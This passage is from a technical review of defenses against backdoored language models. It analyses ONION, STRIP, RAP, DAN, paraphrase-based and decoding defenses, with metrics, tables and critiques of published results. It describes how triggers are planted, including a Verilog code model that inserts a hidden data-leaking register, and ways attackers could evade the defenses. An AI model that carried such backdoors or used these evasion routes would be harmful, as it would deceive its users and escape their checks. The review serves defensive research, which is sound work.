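The first factor is the fraction of attack success that the defense removes, and the second is the fraction of accuracy that it keeps. For large language models, TrojAI replaced accuracy with the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. A perfect defense scores 1, and one that leaves the attack untouched scores 0. (Pang and colleagues use "fidelity" for something unrelated, the resemblance between a triggered image and the original.)

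With Qi and colleagues' figures for the rare-word trigger on SST-2, ONION scores:

(100 − 38.05)/100 × 89.95/90.88 = 0.6195 × 0.990 = 0.61

A "defense" that ignores the text and always answers with the non-target label stops every attack, so the first factor is 1. In this test set, 912 of the 1,821 reviews belong to the non-target class, so the accuracy is 50.08% and the Fidelity is 50.08/90.88, or 0.55. This classifier is useless, but it scores almost as well as ONION.

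On TrojAI's leaderboard for large language models, two entries left the models with average MMLU scores of 0.25 and 0.23, about what guessing would give on a test with four answers per question. These entries still had Fidelities of 0.30 and 0.22, while the leading entry had a Fidelity of 0.52 and an average MMLU score of 0.58. The leaderboard ranked the two entries at the bottom, but someone who saw only the Fidelity of 0.30 could mistake that entry for a modest defense that leaves the model usable.

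Fidelity also isn't meaningful for a clean model, because the model has no backdoor for the first factor to measure. The leaderboard therefore lists the clean models' average MMLU score separately.

Work on image models often uses the defense effectiveness rating (DER). *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) gives it as:

DER = [max(0, ΔASR) − max(0, ΔCACC) + 1] / 2

Both differences are fractions here, so a fall of 62 points is 0.62. Doing nothing scores 0.5. ONION scores 0.81 and the constant answer scores 0.80, so the two are even closer than under Fidelity. The second "max" turns any gain in accuracy into zero, and Xu and colleagues point out that this hides the suspicious gains on undertrained models.

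*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* also picks the detection threshold that gives the highest DER. Users can't do that because calculating the DER requires triggered inputs, so they should expect a somewhat worse result.

### When a defense pays for itself

Both scores weigh attack success against clean accuracy at a fixed rate. In the DER, a one-percentage-point drop in attack success offsets a one-point loss of clean accuracy. That would be reasonable if triggered inputs were as common as clean ones and did the same harm, but in practice they are probably rare and may do far more harm.

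The exchange rate can be worked out for a particular use. Let p be the share of inputs that contain the trigger, H the harm of one successful attack and h the harm of one ordinary error. Among N inputs, pN contain the trigger and (1 − p)N do not. The defense prevents pN · ΔASR successful attacks, which saves pN · ΔASR · H. It adds (1 − p)N · ΔCACC ordinary errors, which cost (1 − p)N · ΔCACC · h. The saving is larger than the cost if

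H/h > (1 − p) · ΔCACC / (p · ΔASR)

Suppose one input in 100,000 contains the trigger. With Qi and colleagues' figures for ONION, the threshold is 99,999 × 0.93/61.95, or about 1,500, so ONION is worth using if one successful attack does more harm than 1,500 misclassified reviews. That seems unlikely for film reviews, but an attack might well do that much harm, relative to a misclassified message, if the model filters malicious messages sent to a company's staff. If one input in 1,000 contained the trigger, the threshold would be about 15.

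The table gives all three measures for rare-word backdoors in BERT on SST-2. The last column is the smallest H/h at which the defense is worth using when p is 1 in 100,000.

| Defense | ASR left (%) | ΔASR | ΔCACC | Fidelity | DER | Break-even H/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONION, Qi and colleagues | 38.05 | 61.95 | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 1,500 |
| ONION, Cui and colleagues | 20.50 | 79.50 | 4.50 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 5,700 |
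| RAP, Cui and colleagues | 91.01 | 8.99 | 2.52 | 0.09 | 0.53 | 28,000 |
| Constant non-target answer | 0 | 100 | 40.80 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 41,000 |
| STRIP, Cui and colleagues | 94.08 | 5.92 | 3.84 | 0.06 | 0.51 | 65,000 |

The break-even ratio separates ONION from the constant answer much more clearly than the combined scores do: 1,500 against 41,000.

The two ONION results make a harder comparison. Cui and colleagues' version removed another 17.55 points of ASR and cost another 3.57 points of accuracy. If these were two settings of one defense on one model, the extra protection would be worth its price only when H/h exceeded about 20,000. Below that the milder version is the better choice, although it has the lower Fidelity and the lower DER. (They may not really be two settings. A stricter threshold would be the obvious explanation, but Qi and colleagues found that changing the threshold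 hardly affected accuracy.)

The threshold of 1,500 is imprecise because it depends on a net difference of 17 reviews. Even if ONION caused 17 errors and corrected none, the 95% interval for ΔCACC would be about 0.5 to 1.4 points, so the threshold could be anywhere from 800 to 2,200. If ONION also corrected some errors, the interval would be wider.

The calculation also assumes that the model has a backdoor. Suppose the chance of that is 1%, and that one input in 100,000 would contain the trigger if there were one. The defense lowers accuracy whether or not the model has a backdoor, but it can help only in the 1% of cases where there is one. With ONION's loss of 0.88 points on a clean model, the threshold rises from 1,500 to about 140,000.

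Attackers may not keep p constant either. With ONION in place, the attack still succeeds on 38% of triggered reviews. An attacker who can keep sending new texts, each with the same chance of success, needs 2.6 attempts on average to get one through. If retrying is easy and nobody notices the failures, the defense loses most of its benefit, so the formula suits one-off attacks better than persistent ones.

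### Rare attacks and false alarms

Even with an FRR of 1%, most alarms can be false when triggered inputs are rare. Suppose a service receives a million inputs, ten of which contain the trigger, and its detector has an FRR of 1% and a FAR of 5%. The detector catches 9 or 10 of the triggered inputs but also rejects about 10,000 clean ones, so only about one alarm in a thousand is real.

In general, the share of alarms that are real, called the precision, is:

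precision = p(1 − FAR) / [p(1 − FAR) + (1 − p)FRR]

When p is much smaller than the FRR, nearly all alarms are false, however low the FAR is. Experiments rarely show this because they tend to use similar numbers of clean and triggered inputs. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, for instance, uses 100 of each. With equal numbers, the detector in the example would have a precision of 99%.

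*PIDS-Bench* (2026) calculates the precision of prompt-injection detectors at different attack rates, keeping each detector and its threshold fixed. For one detector, 89% of alarms were real when one input in ten was an attack, 43% when one in a hundred was, and 7% when one in a thousand was. A smaller detector's precision fell from 81% to 4% over the same range. The same arithmetic applies to backdoor detectors.

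Half the alarms in the example would be real if the FRR were about 1 in 105,000. Confirming a rate that low would take more than 300,000 clean inputs with no false alarms, and the SST-2 test set has only 1,821 reviews.

Whether 10,000 false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens to the rejected inputs. Reviewing each one for a minute would take a person about 167 hours. Let r be the cost of one check. If every triggered input would otherwise succeed, the detector is worth using when H/r exceeds (1 − p)FRR / [p(1 − FAR)], which is about 1,050 here. A bank might accept a thousand short checks to stop one fraudulent payment. A chat service that refused 10,000 harmless requests would probably lose users, and its staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms.

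### What accuracy leaves out

A defense that preserves accuracy can still be too slow or need too much computation. Yang and colleagues count the model runs each defense needs per input. RAP needs two. STRIP needs one for the original text and one for each altered copy. ONION needs one run of the classifier, one run of GPT-2 on the whole text, and another run of GPT-2 for each word, so a 200-word review takes 201 runs of GPT-2. Running these in parallel shortens the delay but doesn't reduce the total computation.

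Abad and colleagues found that only about 5% of the papers they reviewed report running times, and they recommend measuring the time with and without the defense on the same hardware. In their own tests, some defenses were slower on clean models than on backdoored ones, and several did not finish within ten hours. On TrojAI's language-model leaderboard, running times range from about 4.5 to 19 hours, and the slowest entry has the lowest Fidelity. A user can accept a delay of hours once, before deployment, but even a second per input may be too much for a busy service.

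Average accuracy can also hide damage to particular groups of inputs. If a defense misclassifies every text of a kind that makes up 2% of the total, ΔCACC is at most 2 points. Yang and colleagues found that ONION tends to delete rude words because they are rare in ordinary text, and the classifier then labels offensive posts as inoffensive. On tweets, ONION's FAR for rare-word triggers was 52% to 56%, compared with 3% to 8% on film, restaurant and product reviews. Some of those tweets presumably passed because ONION had deleted the insults, whether or not it had deleted the trigger, and an attacker could exploit that without a backdoor.

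In Qi and colleagues' own data, ONION deleted at least one word from 524 of the 1,821 clean reviews. The model classified 82% of these correctly, compared with 90% of the reviews that ONION left alone. (The 90% may be a misprint for 93%, since only 93% agrees with the overall accuracy of 89.95%.) Part of the gap may have existed before the deletions, because reviews full of rare words may be harder to classify. Reporting accuracy separately for each class, and for edited and unedited texts, would show where accuracy suffers and take little extra work.

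BackdoorBench separately measures robust accuracy, the share of triggered inputs that get their correct label, which neither ASR nor CACC shows. With two classes, a defense that always answers gives the correct label whenever the attack fails, because it is the only other label. With four, a sports story that the attacker wanted labeled "business" may be labeled "world", so the attack fails but the label is still wrong. A defense that rejects the story also stops the attack, but gives the user no answer. A wrong or missing answer matters when the sender is innocent, for instance someone who copied text containing the trigger.

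With generative models, a defense can reduce the quality of the writing. Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, planted backdoors that make a model write with a slant about a chosen topic, and tried two defenses. CROW fine-tunes the suspect model so that its internal states change more evenly from layer to layer. CleanGen runs a second, trusted model alongside and replaces words to which the suspect model gives an unusually high probability. Both defenses weakened the backdoors, but each either substantially lowered the MMLU score or required a lot of extra computation.

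A stable MMLU score would not have shown that the model remained as useful, because MMLU only tests whether it picks the right answer. A model can keep choosing the right letter while its explanations become repetitive or its code stops working. CleanGen takes some words from another model, so the text may also take on that model's weaknesses. Das and colleagues measured usefulness with MMLU and left coding and fiction to later work.

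## What can a defense do by removing suspicious words from the input?

If a trigger is a word that an attacker has inserted, a defender can try to delete it before the suspect model reads the text. ONION does this by looking for words that make a text less fluent. Qi and colleagues measure fluency by perplexity, which they compute with GPT-2, a separate language model. For a text of n words:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σ ln P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁))

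P is the probability that GPT-2 assigns to each word given the words before it. If every word had a probability of 1/50, the perplexity would be 50.

ONION has four steps:

1. Compute the perplexity p₀ of the whole text.
2. Delete each word in turn and compute the perplexity pᵢ of what remains.
3. Give each word the suspicion score fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ, the fall in perplexity when that word is missing.
4. Delete every word whose score is above a threshold, and pass the rest to the suspect model.

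One example in the ONION paper is "Jagger the actor is someone you want to tq see again", where "tq" is the trigger. Deleting "tq" lowers the sentence's perplexity by 211.49, and deleting "Jagger" lowers it by 85.85. ONION removes both words, so the classifier receives "the actor is someone you want to see again", which loses the name but keeps the praise.

Because the scores come entirely from GPT-2, ONION works even with an online service that returns only labels.

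### Results on classifiers

Qi and colleagues tested ONION on a BiLSTM and on BERT, using SST-2, OffensEval and AG News. They tested BERT both straight after planting the backdoor and after further fine-tuning on clean data. Four of the five attacks insert one word per film review, three per tweet and five per news item. The fifth inserts a fixed sentence such as "I watched this 3D movie". On average, ONION lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by 56 percentage points and clean accuracy by 0.99 points.

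The average hides large differences between triggers. The table gives ΔASR, the fall in ASR, in percentage points.

| Trigger | Average ΔASR, all datasets | ΔASR on SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Words of middling frequency | 78 | 65 to 68 |
| Common words | 65 | 12 to 55 |
| Rare words | 49 | 37 to 60 |
| Rare words, RIPPLES method | 41 | 38 |
| Fixed sentence | 38 | 22 to 34 |

Surprisingly, rare words were harder to stop than more frequent ones, and the paper doesn't explain why. Perhaps a backdoor tied to frequent words, which also occur in clean training texts, stops working once ONION deletes some of the inserted words. That can't be the full explanation, because the SST-2 reviews contain only one inserted word each.

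The average accuracy loss of 0.99 matches a draft from August 2021. The entries in the version published that November average 1.07, mainly because one loss on AG News changed from 0.92 to 6.39 points. The published table gives that model a clean accuracy of 99.87%, identical to its ASR and more than five points above any other model on that dataset. This is almost certainly a copying error, and it explains the 6.39-point loss, since 99.87 − 6.39 is 93.48, a normal accuracy for a defended model. With 0.92 restored, the average is 0.96.

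### Where the remaining 38% comes from

For the rare-word backdoor in BERT on SST-2, Qi and colleagues counted what ONION deleted from each of the 912 triggered reviews. ONION missed the trigger in 222 of them, and the model labeled all 222 as positive, as the attacker wanted. ONION deleted the trigger from the other 690, but the model still labeled 125 of those (18.12%) as positive. In total, the model labeled 347 of the 912 reviews (38.05%) as positive.

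Those 125 reviews no longer contained the trigger, so the backdoor did not cause their labels. Sorting the 690 reviews by how many ordinary words ONION also deleted shows what did:

| Ordinary words also deleted | Reviews | Labeled positive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 330 | 14.85% |
| 1 | 180 | 15.00% |
| 2 | 93 | 24.73% |
| 3 | 45 | 26.67% |
| 4 or more | 42 | 33.33% |

In the top row, ONION deleted only the trigger, which restored the original reviews. The model misclassified 14.85% of these, as it would have without an attacker. At that rate, about 102 of the 125 errors are ordinary mistakes. The other 23 or so may have occurred because ONION deleted useful words, or because reviews full of unusual words are harder to classify even before any deletion. ASR rises as more ordinary words are deleted, but most reviews lost at most one, so Qi and colleagues' conclusion that mistaken deletions have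 little effect on ASR is true overall.

The backdoor therefore determined the label in at most 222 of 912 cases, or 24%, rather than 38%. The defense could lower that share only by catching more of the triggers.

(The published table gives a ΔASR of 59.70 for this experiment, which would leave an ASR of 40.30%. The breakdown in the same paper still adds up to 38.05%, which matches the 61.95 in the draft.)

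### Choosing the threshold

A lower threshold catches more triggers but also deletes more ordinary words. No threshold separates the two perfectly. In the paper's examples, the trigger "mb" scores 86.88 in one review and the harmless word "soccer" scores 86.90 in another, so any threshold that catches this "mb" also deletes "soccer".

Qi and colleagues set the threshold as low as they could without hurting accuracy on the validation set. For users without a validation set, they also tried a threshold of zero, which deletes every word whose removal improves fluency at all. On SST-2, this raised the average ΔASR from 44 to 58 points and the average accuracy loss from 1.4 to 2.15 points.

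With a threshold of zero, ONION reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of the rare-word backdoor in BERT to 15.60%. Ordinary mistakes would produce 14.85%, so ONION must have deleted nearly every trigger. The accuracy loss rose from 0.94 to 1.93 points. In the fine-tuned BERT, the drop in ASR (ΔASR) grew from 37.15 to 81.76 points, but the accuracy loss quadrupled to 3.80 points.

ONION can therefore stop more attacks without a validation set than with one. A validation set lets the user limit the accuracy loss, and without one the user can't tell how large that loss is.

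A threshold copied from another paper may have the wrong sign, so it is worth checking. *MSDT* (2022), which describes a variant of ONION built on a different kind of language model, gives ONION's thresholds as −100 to 0. With the score defined as p₀ − pᵢ, a threshold of −100 would delete most words in most texts. The range probably applies to the reverse definition, pᵢ − p₀.

### Long texts

ONION runs GPT-2 once for every word, so longer texts take longer to process. *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports about one second for a 19-word SST-2 review and two seconds for a 228-word IMDB review.

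A more serious problem is that one odd word hardly changes the perplexity of a long text. Let sᵢ = −ln P be the surprise of word i. If deleting the word leaves the surprise of the others unchanged, the definition of perplexity gives:

ln p₀ − ln pᵢ = (sᵢ − ln p₀) / (n − 1)

Suppose a text has a perplexity of 100 and contains a trigger with a surprise of 12. Deleting the trigger lowers the perplexity by about 32 if the text has 20 words, but only by about 3 if it has 228. With a threshold that suits short texts, the defense would miss the trigger in the long one. With a threshold below 3, it would probably delete many ordinary words.

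When Li and colleagues ran ONION on IMDB reviews with five inserted words each, ASR fell by less than 0.2 points. But Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *ParaFuzz* that ONION caught 90% of IMDB reviews containing the trigger "cf", and that 99% of the reviews it flagged contained the trigger. They reported the best result among several thresholds, and a user who doesn't know the trigger couldn't tell which threshold that was. Li and colleagues used the lowest threshold that reduced accuracy on clean validation data by at most 2%. The number of inserted words and the scoring method may also have contributed to the difference. At the least, ONION's performance on long texts depends heavily on the setup.

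### Fluent triggers

ONION has trouble detecting a fixed trigger sentence because the sentence's words fit together. Deleting "watched" from "I watched this 3D movie" leaves "I this 3D movie", which is less fluent, so "watched" gets a low or even negative score. Deleting the whole sentence would make the review more fluent, but ONION only tests one word at a time. Even if it removes one or two words, the rest may still activate the backdoor. In Li and colleagues' rerun on SST-2, ONION lowered the fixed sentence's ASR by only 3.79 points, compared with 24.40 in the original test on BERT.

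Qi and colleagues also tried searching for combinations of words to delete. Their genetic algorithm starts with 60 copies of the text, each missing a random 10% to 30% of its words. For up to 20 rounds, it splices copies together, deletes more words and favors the versions with the lowest perplexity. They judged that it did no better than ONION overall and took too long.

Against the fixed sentence, however, the defense did clearly better than ONION by their own figures. Its average ΔASR across the three datasets was 62 points, compared with 38 for ONION. For BERT on AG News it was 91 points, compared with 51 to 63. But accuracy fell by an average of about 5 points instead of about 1, and the defense potentially needs more than a thousand runs of GPT-2 per text. A user who fears sentence triggers and handles few texts might accept these drawbacks.

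Removing suspicious words works even less well against triggers based on syntax or style, because no inserted word stands out. The published version of *ONION* acknowledges this limit, along with similar limits against trigger sentences written to fit their context and triggers that replace words with synonyms.

### Masking the words that sway the model

A defender with the model's weights can look for the words that most influence its prediction, whether or not they fit the sentence naturally. AttDef, proposed by Li and colleagues, works backwards through the suspect model to calculate how much each word contributed to the predicted label. It then replaces the highest-contributing words with a mask symbol and runs the model again.

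A word can be important to a classifier's prediction without being a trigger. For example, "terrible" may decide the label of a clean review. AttDef therefore first runs each text through ELECTRA, a language model trained to detect replaced words, and leaves the text unchanged if ELECTRA flags nothing. On SST-2, this filter cut the average accuracy loss from 7.39 to 1.77 points. The filter makes little difference on IMDB, because ELECTRA also flags 93% of the clean reviews.

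| Dataset | ΔASR, ONION | ΔASR, AttDef |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 44.86 | 50.72 |
| OffensEval | 63.50 | 24.37 |
| AG News | 68.90 | 66.94 |
| IMDB | 0.14 | 51.33 |
| Average | 44.35 | 48.34 |

Li and colleagues emphasize AttDef's higher average, but that lead depends entirely on IMDB. Without IMDB, ONION averages 59 points and AttDef 47. AttDef did better against the fixed sentence on three of the four datasets, though its ΔASR on SST-2 was still only 22.63. It did poorly on tweets partly because the influence was split among three inserted triggers. With one trigger per tweet, its ΔASR rose to 60.73, still below ONION's 69.03.

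### Rewriting the whole text

Paraphrasing can remove a trigger that has no single suspicious word. ParaFuzz, a defense proposed by Yan and colleagues, uses ChatGPT to paraphrase each input and flags the input if the classifier's label changes. The reasoning is that a paraphrase keeps the meaning, so a label that depends on the meaning should stay the same.

Getting ChatGPT to drop the trigger is difficult. Given a simple request, it swapped a few words for synonyms but kept the syntactic structure, the Biblical style and the trigger word "likelihood". It also tried to make sense of meaningless phrases. When the trigger "mostly fixer embodiment conscience" came before "Great note books!!" in a product review, ChatGPT produced "Nice little book, mostly for fixing your conscience."

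Yan and colleagues therefore search for a better instruction. They try different endings for "Paraphrase these sentences and make them" and keep the ones that best separate clean from triggered validation texts. Successful endings include "sound like a young girl" and "gossiping like a school girl", which push the text far from Biblical prose.

ParaFuzz's search for an instruction needs triggered examples, which the user doesn't have. Yan and colleagues make substitutes with PICCOLO, a trigger-inversion tool that searches for strings that activate the suspect model's backdoor. They describe a defender who can only query the model, but trigger-inversion tools normally use the model's gradients, so ParaFuzz probably requires access to the weights during the search and only the model's output labels afterward.

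In the table, recall is the share of triggered inputs that the defense flags, and precision is again the share of alarms that are real.

| Trigger and dataset | ONION recall / precision | ParaFuzz recall / precision |
|---|---|---|
| "cf", IMDB | 90% / 99% | 90% / 97% |
| Style, SST-2 | 63% / 53% | 88% / 91% |
| Syntax, AG News | 6% / 69% | 66% / 94% |

ParaFuzz does much better on style and syntactic triggers, though it still misses a third of the syntactic ones. Its precision would be lower in use, because half of the test inputs contained triggers. Judging by the figures for style triggers on SST-2, ParaFuzz flags about 9% of clean reviews. It also sends every input to another company's model, which some users won't be able to do with private text.

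### Generative models

A chat model doesn't output a class label that a defense can compare before and after rewriting the prompt. *Probe before You Talk* (2025) describes an adaptation that translates the prompt into German and back, then checks how much the response changes. A similar test deletes words from the prompt, but its assumptions, according to the paper, suit classifiers better than chat models trained to refuse harmful requests.

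The alternative is to clean the prompt and use whatever the model then writes. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three backdoored models that write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. When a prompt contains the trigger, the model adds a hidden register that copies the circuit's input and could leak it, but the circuit still passes its functional tests. The triggers were "cf" inserted three times, the sentence "Make sure the code is correct", and a request for a "security Verilog module" instead of a "Verilog module".

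The table gives averages over the three models on VerilogEval, a set of 156 design tasks. The last column is the share of tasks where the first answer passed all functional tests.

| Defense | ASR, "cf" | ASR, sentence | ASR, "security" | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 89% | 88% | 41% |
| ONION, deleting 1 word | 89% | 67% | 86% | 39% |
| ONION, deleting 5 words | 36% | 65% | 79% | 35% |
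| Translation to Chinese and back | 51% | 68% | 86% | 43% |
| Paraphrase by GPT-5 | 12% | 10% | 49% | 40% |

This version of ONION deletes a fixed number of words instead of using a threshold. Deleting one word can't remove three copies of "cf", so the first row for ONION is weak evidence about the original method. Deleting five words worked much better on ResBench, a set of 56 tasks with shorter prompts, where the average ASR fell to 12%. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the shorter prompts, since a trigger stands out more in a short text.

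Paraphrasing did best on VerilogEval, but it often turned "security" into "secure" or "safe", and some models reacted to those synonyms too. On ResBench, the ASR for this trigger after paraphrasing was 14% for CodeLlama and 61% for Qwen2.5-Coder. The experiment may exaggerate the problem because the instruction asked GPT-5 to turn an unsafe prompt into a "safe" one, which could encourage words that resemble this trigger.

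For the last column, Yang and colleagues measured the defended models' success on prompts containing the triggers, so the figures don't show how much each defense harms ordinary requests.

Results on other language models are just as uneven. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) reports that ONION substantially weakened one attack on AG News but left others with success rates at or near 100%.

Yang and colleagues propose a defense that doesn't try to recognize the trigger. They assume an attacker will hide it in wording that doesn't affect what the circuit does, because changing the function could make the design fail its tests. A small language model reduces the prompt to its functional requirements, such as "8-bit synchronous counter". The code model then scores every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) twice, once from the full prompt and once from the reduced one. The defense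 combines the scores:

combined = reduced + e^(−βD) · (full − reduced)

D measures how much the two sets of scores differ, and β sets the strength of the defense. The full prompt has nearly its normal influence when the scores agree, but the model relies on the reduced prompt when they differ sharply. The average attack success rate on VerilogEval fell to 2.16%, and the models passed about 44% of the tasks.

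Yang and colleagues also offer a proof that no trigger can shift the scores by more than 1/(βe) after the defense, where e is about 2.718. The proof assumes that D is about as large as the shift. But D is the root mean square difference over the whole vocabulary of V tokens, so a shift of Δ in only one token's score gives D = Δ/√V. The maximum shift after the defense is then √V/(βe), which is about 180 times the claimed limit for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. An attacker who could concentrate the backdoor's effect on a few tokens might therefore get past the defense.

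An attacker could also disguise the trigger as a functional requirement, such as "add a debug output port". Yang and colleagues discuss such an attack but did not test it. They tested discarding the whole description and keeping only the circuit's name and its list of inputs and outputs. With β set high enough, ASR fell to zero, but Qwen2.5-Coder passed only 17% of the tasks instead of 46%.

The method also needs more access than its description suggests. It is meant for users who reach the model through an online interface but can change how it generates text. That requires scores for the whole vocabulary at every step, which few services return, so in practice the method suits people who run the model themselves.

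A defender can also rewrite the data before training. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) uses a language model to rewrite potentially poisoned data and reports better protection than earlier defenses across four language models and five backdoor patterns. Like filtering the training data, this approach doesn't help someone who downloads a model that already has a backdoor.

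## What can a defense learn by querying the deployed model?

Deleting or rewriting words works only if it removes the trigger. A defender can also leave the trigger in place, change something else, and see how the model responds. Attackers want a backdoor that works on any input, so a triggered text should keep its label even when most of its content changes, unlike an ordinary text.

Yang and colleagues took a BERT model trained on Amazon product reviews, with a backdoor triggered by "cf", and gave it texts of 200 random words with "cf" inserted. The model labeled 99.56% of them as positive. The other words had almost no influence on the label, and a defender can measure this by querying the model.

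### Replacing part of the text: STRIP

The idea comes from work on images. In *STRIP*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) trained a model to read handwritten digits and planted a backdoor that turned any digit with a small square in the corner into a 7. They then blended a picture of an 8 with pictures of other digits. The model's predictions varied from blend to blend, but when the 8 had the square, the model predicted 7 every time.

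Texts cannot be blended like pictures, so Gao, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method*, replace some of the words instead. Yang and colleagues describe the version they used for text:

1. Make N copies of the input.
2. In each copy, replace a random k% of the words with words from texts of other classes.
3. Run the model on every copy and read the probability of each label.
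4. Compute the average entropy, and reject the input if it is below a threshold.

Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is. With yₙᵢ as the probability of label i for copy n, the average is:

H = −(1/N) · Σₙ Σᵢ yₙᵢ log₂ yₙᵢ

With two labels, a copy contributes 1 if the model gives each label 50%, and nearly 0 if it is almost certain. Here is an invented example with four copies of a film review:

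| Review | Probability of "positive" in the four copies | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.95, 0.70, 0.40, 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Triggered | 0.99, 0.98, 0.99, 0.97 | 0.12 |
| Triggered, but the fourth copy lost the trigger | 0.99, 0.98, 0.99, 0.40 | 0.32 |

With a threshold of 0.3, STRIP would reject the review in the second row and accept the one in the third.

STRIP is described as measuring whether the predicted label varies across copies, but its formula averages the uncertainty within each copy. If the four probabilities were 0.99, 0.01, 0.99 and 0.01, the label would change from each copy to the next, but the average entropy would be 0.08, and STRIP would reject a review that behaves just as a clean one should. Taking the entropy of the average probability would instead give 1. STRIP therefore depends on the replacement words making the model unsure, which may not happen with a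 very confident classifier.

Gao and colleagues tested film reviews and consumer complaints on two older kinds of network, an LSTM and a one-dimensional convolutional network. They allowed a false rejection rate (FRR, the share of clean inputs rejected) of 3%. At that setting, the average false acceptance rate (FAR, the share of triggered inputs let through) was 1.1%.

Yang and colleagues got much worse results on BERT, which they attribute to the number of triggers. The original design relies on several trigger words per text, so that at least one usually survives the replacements. If STRIP replaces 40% of the words, at least one of three trigger words survives in about 94% of the copies, but a single trigger word survives in only 60%. The remaining copies look like copies of a clean text and raise the entropy.

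A lower k would protect the trigger but leave clean texts nearly unchanged. The best k in Yang and colleagues' tests ranged from 5% to 70%, depending on the dataset and the attack. They chose it for each attack by looking at the detection results, which a user without triggered inputs cannot do. So even their figures for STRIP are probably better than a user would get.

### Adding one tuned word: RAP

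RAP uses one carefully chosen change instead of many random ones. It adds a special word to each text the model gives the protected label, which is the label the user expects an attacker to want. The word should noticeably lower the model's confidence on a clean text but make little difference on a triggered one.

No ordinary word does this reliably. Yang and colleagues found it very hard, and sometimes impossible, to find a single word that lowers the confidence on all clean texts by a controlled amount. They therefore make one. They take a rare word such as "mb" and adjust its embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model, leaving every other parameter alone. Let d be the fall in the protected label's probability when the word is added:

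d = p(x) − p(x + word)

Training minimizes this loss over the clean validation texts that have the protected label:

max(0, 0.1 − d) + max(0, d − 0.3)

The loss is zero when the probability falls by between 0.1 and 0.3. The lower limit makes the word strong enough to affect clean texts, and the upper limit keeps it from overpowering the trigger too.

To set the threshold, the user sorts the validation texts by d. With 1,000 texts and an allowed FRR of 1%, the threshold is roughly the tenth-smallest fall. Suppose the threshold is 0.08. A new review whose probability of being positive falls from 0.97 to 0.80 passes, because the fall of 0.17 is above the threshold. A review whose probability falls only from 0.99 to 0.98 is rejected as triggered, because the fall is just 0.01.

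Yang and colleagues compared RAP with STRIP on BERT, with one trigger per text and an allowed false rejection rate (FRR) of 1%. The table gives the false acceptance rate (FAR) in percent.

| Dataset | Rare word, STRIP | Rare word, RAP | Fixed sentence, STRIP | Fixed sentence, RAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 3.88 | 0.20 | 27.78 | 1.35 |
| Yelp reviews | 31.38 | 0.00 | 31.02 | 0.07 |
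| Amazon reviews | 5.08 | 0.01 | 1.37 | 0.00 |
| Tweets | 10.75 | 0.00 | 29.85 | 0.03 |
| Jigsaw comments | 72.84 | 0.00 | 82.81 | 0.08 |

RAP's weakest result in these main tests was a FAR of 9.67% on the Jigsaw comments, against an attack that changes only the trigger word's embedding. STRIP missed 69% there. RAP also held up when the researchers fine-tuned the backdoored models on clean data before using them. Its FAR then stayed below 9% in all six tests, while STRIP's ranged from 11% to 71%. For these tests they lowered the two limits in the loss to 0.05 and 0.2, expecting fine-tuning to weaken the backdoor. (Cui and colleagues later got far worse results for both defenses.)

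RAP is tuned only once, before deployment, but the tuning requires access to the model's weights, so RAP does not suit a model behind an online service. STRIP can work there if the service returns probabilities, but with 20 perturbed copies of each input it needs 21 predictions per input, compared with two for RAP.

RAP also depends on the user guessing the attacker's target label. If the target is "negative" and the user protects "positive", RAP never examines the triggered inputs. Yang and colleagues suggest repeating the procedure for every label, which becomes tedious when there are many labels.

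They also prove that a suitable word exists under certain conditions. One is that the trigger works on every input outside the target class, which the random-word experiment supports. Another is that a small change to the input can lower the model's confidence on clean texts enough. They support this with earlier research showing that tiny changes fool many kinds of model, but they don't check the exact condition themselves. The proof explains why RAP should work against a strong backdoor but gives little reason to expect it to work against a weak one.

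### Reading internal features: DAN

A model turns a text into a series of internal vectors, or features, before labeling it. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022) found in *Expose Backdoors on the Way* that the vectors for triggered texts tend to lie far from those for clean texts, even when the output looks normal. Their detector, DAN, measures that distance.

DAN reads the vector that BERT computes for the text as a whole after each of its 12 layers. For each layer i and class j, it estimates the average vector cᵢⱼ of clean validation texts. It also estimates Σᵢ, a matrix describing how clean texts vary around those averages. The distance of a new text with vector fᵢ(x) is:

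Mᵢ(x) = minⱼ (fᵢ(x) − cᵢⱼ)ᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ (fᵢ(x) − cᵢⱼ)

This is the Mahalanobis distance, and the minimum picks the nearest class. It gives less weight to directions in which clean texts already vary a lot. The distances are on different scales in different layers, so DAN standardizes them and takes the largest:

score(x) = maxᵢ (Mᵢ(x) − μᵢ) / σᵢ

Here μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of clean texts' distances in layer i. DAN estimates them on the fifth of the validation set that it held out from the first step, because distances would be too small if measured on the texts used to compute that step's averages.

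Taking the maximum matters because different backdoors show up in different layers. Chen and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the probability that a random triggered text scores higher than a random clean one (50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation). For a rare-word trigger on SST-2, AUROC was 54% in the first layer and 100% from the seventh to the eleventh. For RIPPLES, a rare-word attack built to survive fine-tuning, AUROC peaked at 99% in the sixth layer and fell to 52% in the last. Averaged over four attacks, a detector that used only the last layer missed 70% of triggered texts, while the full method missed 0.8%.

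The main tests cover six attacks with rare words or sentences and allow an FRR of 5%. The table gives the average FAR in percent. For the last two rows, Chen and colleagues planted five of the backdoors using one dataset and then fine-tuned the model on clean SST-2 data.

| Test | STRIP | ONION | RAP | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 77.40 | 39.53 | 9.31 | 0.51 |
| IMDB | 27.20 | 25.09 | 13.62 | 3.12 |
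| Tweets | 36.52 | 67.69 | 18.58 | 9.47 |
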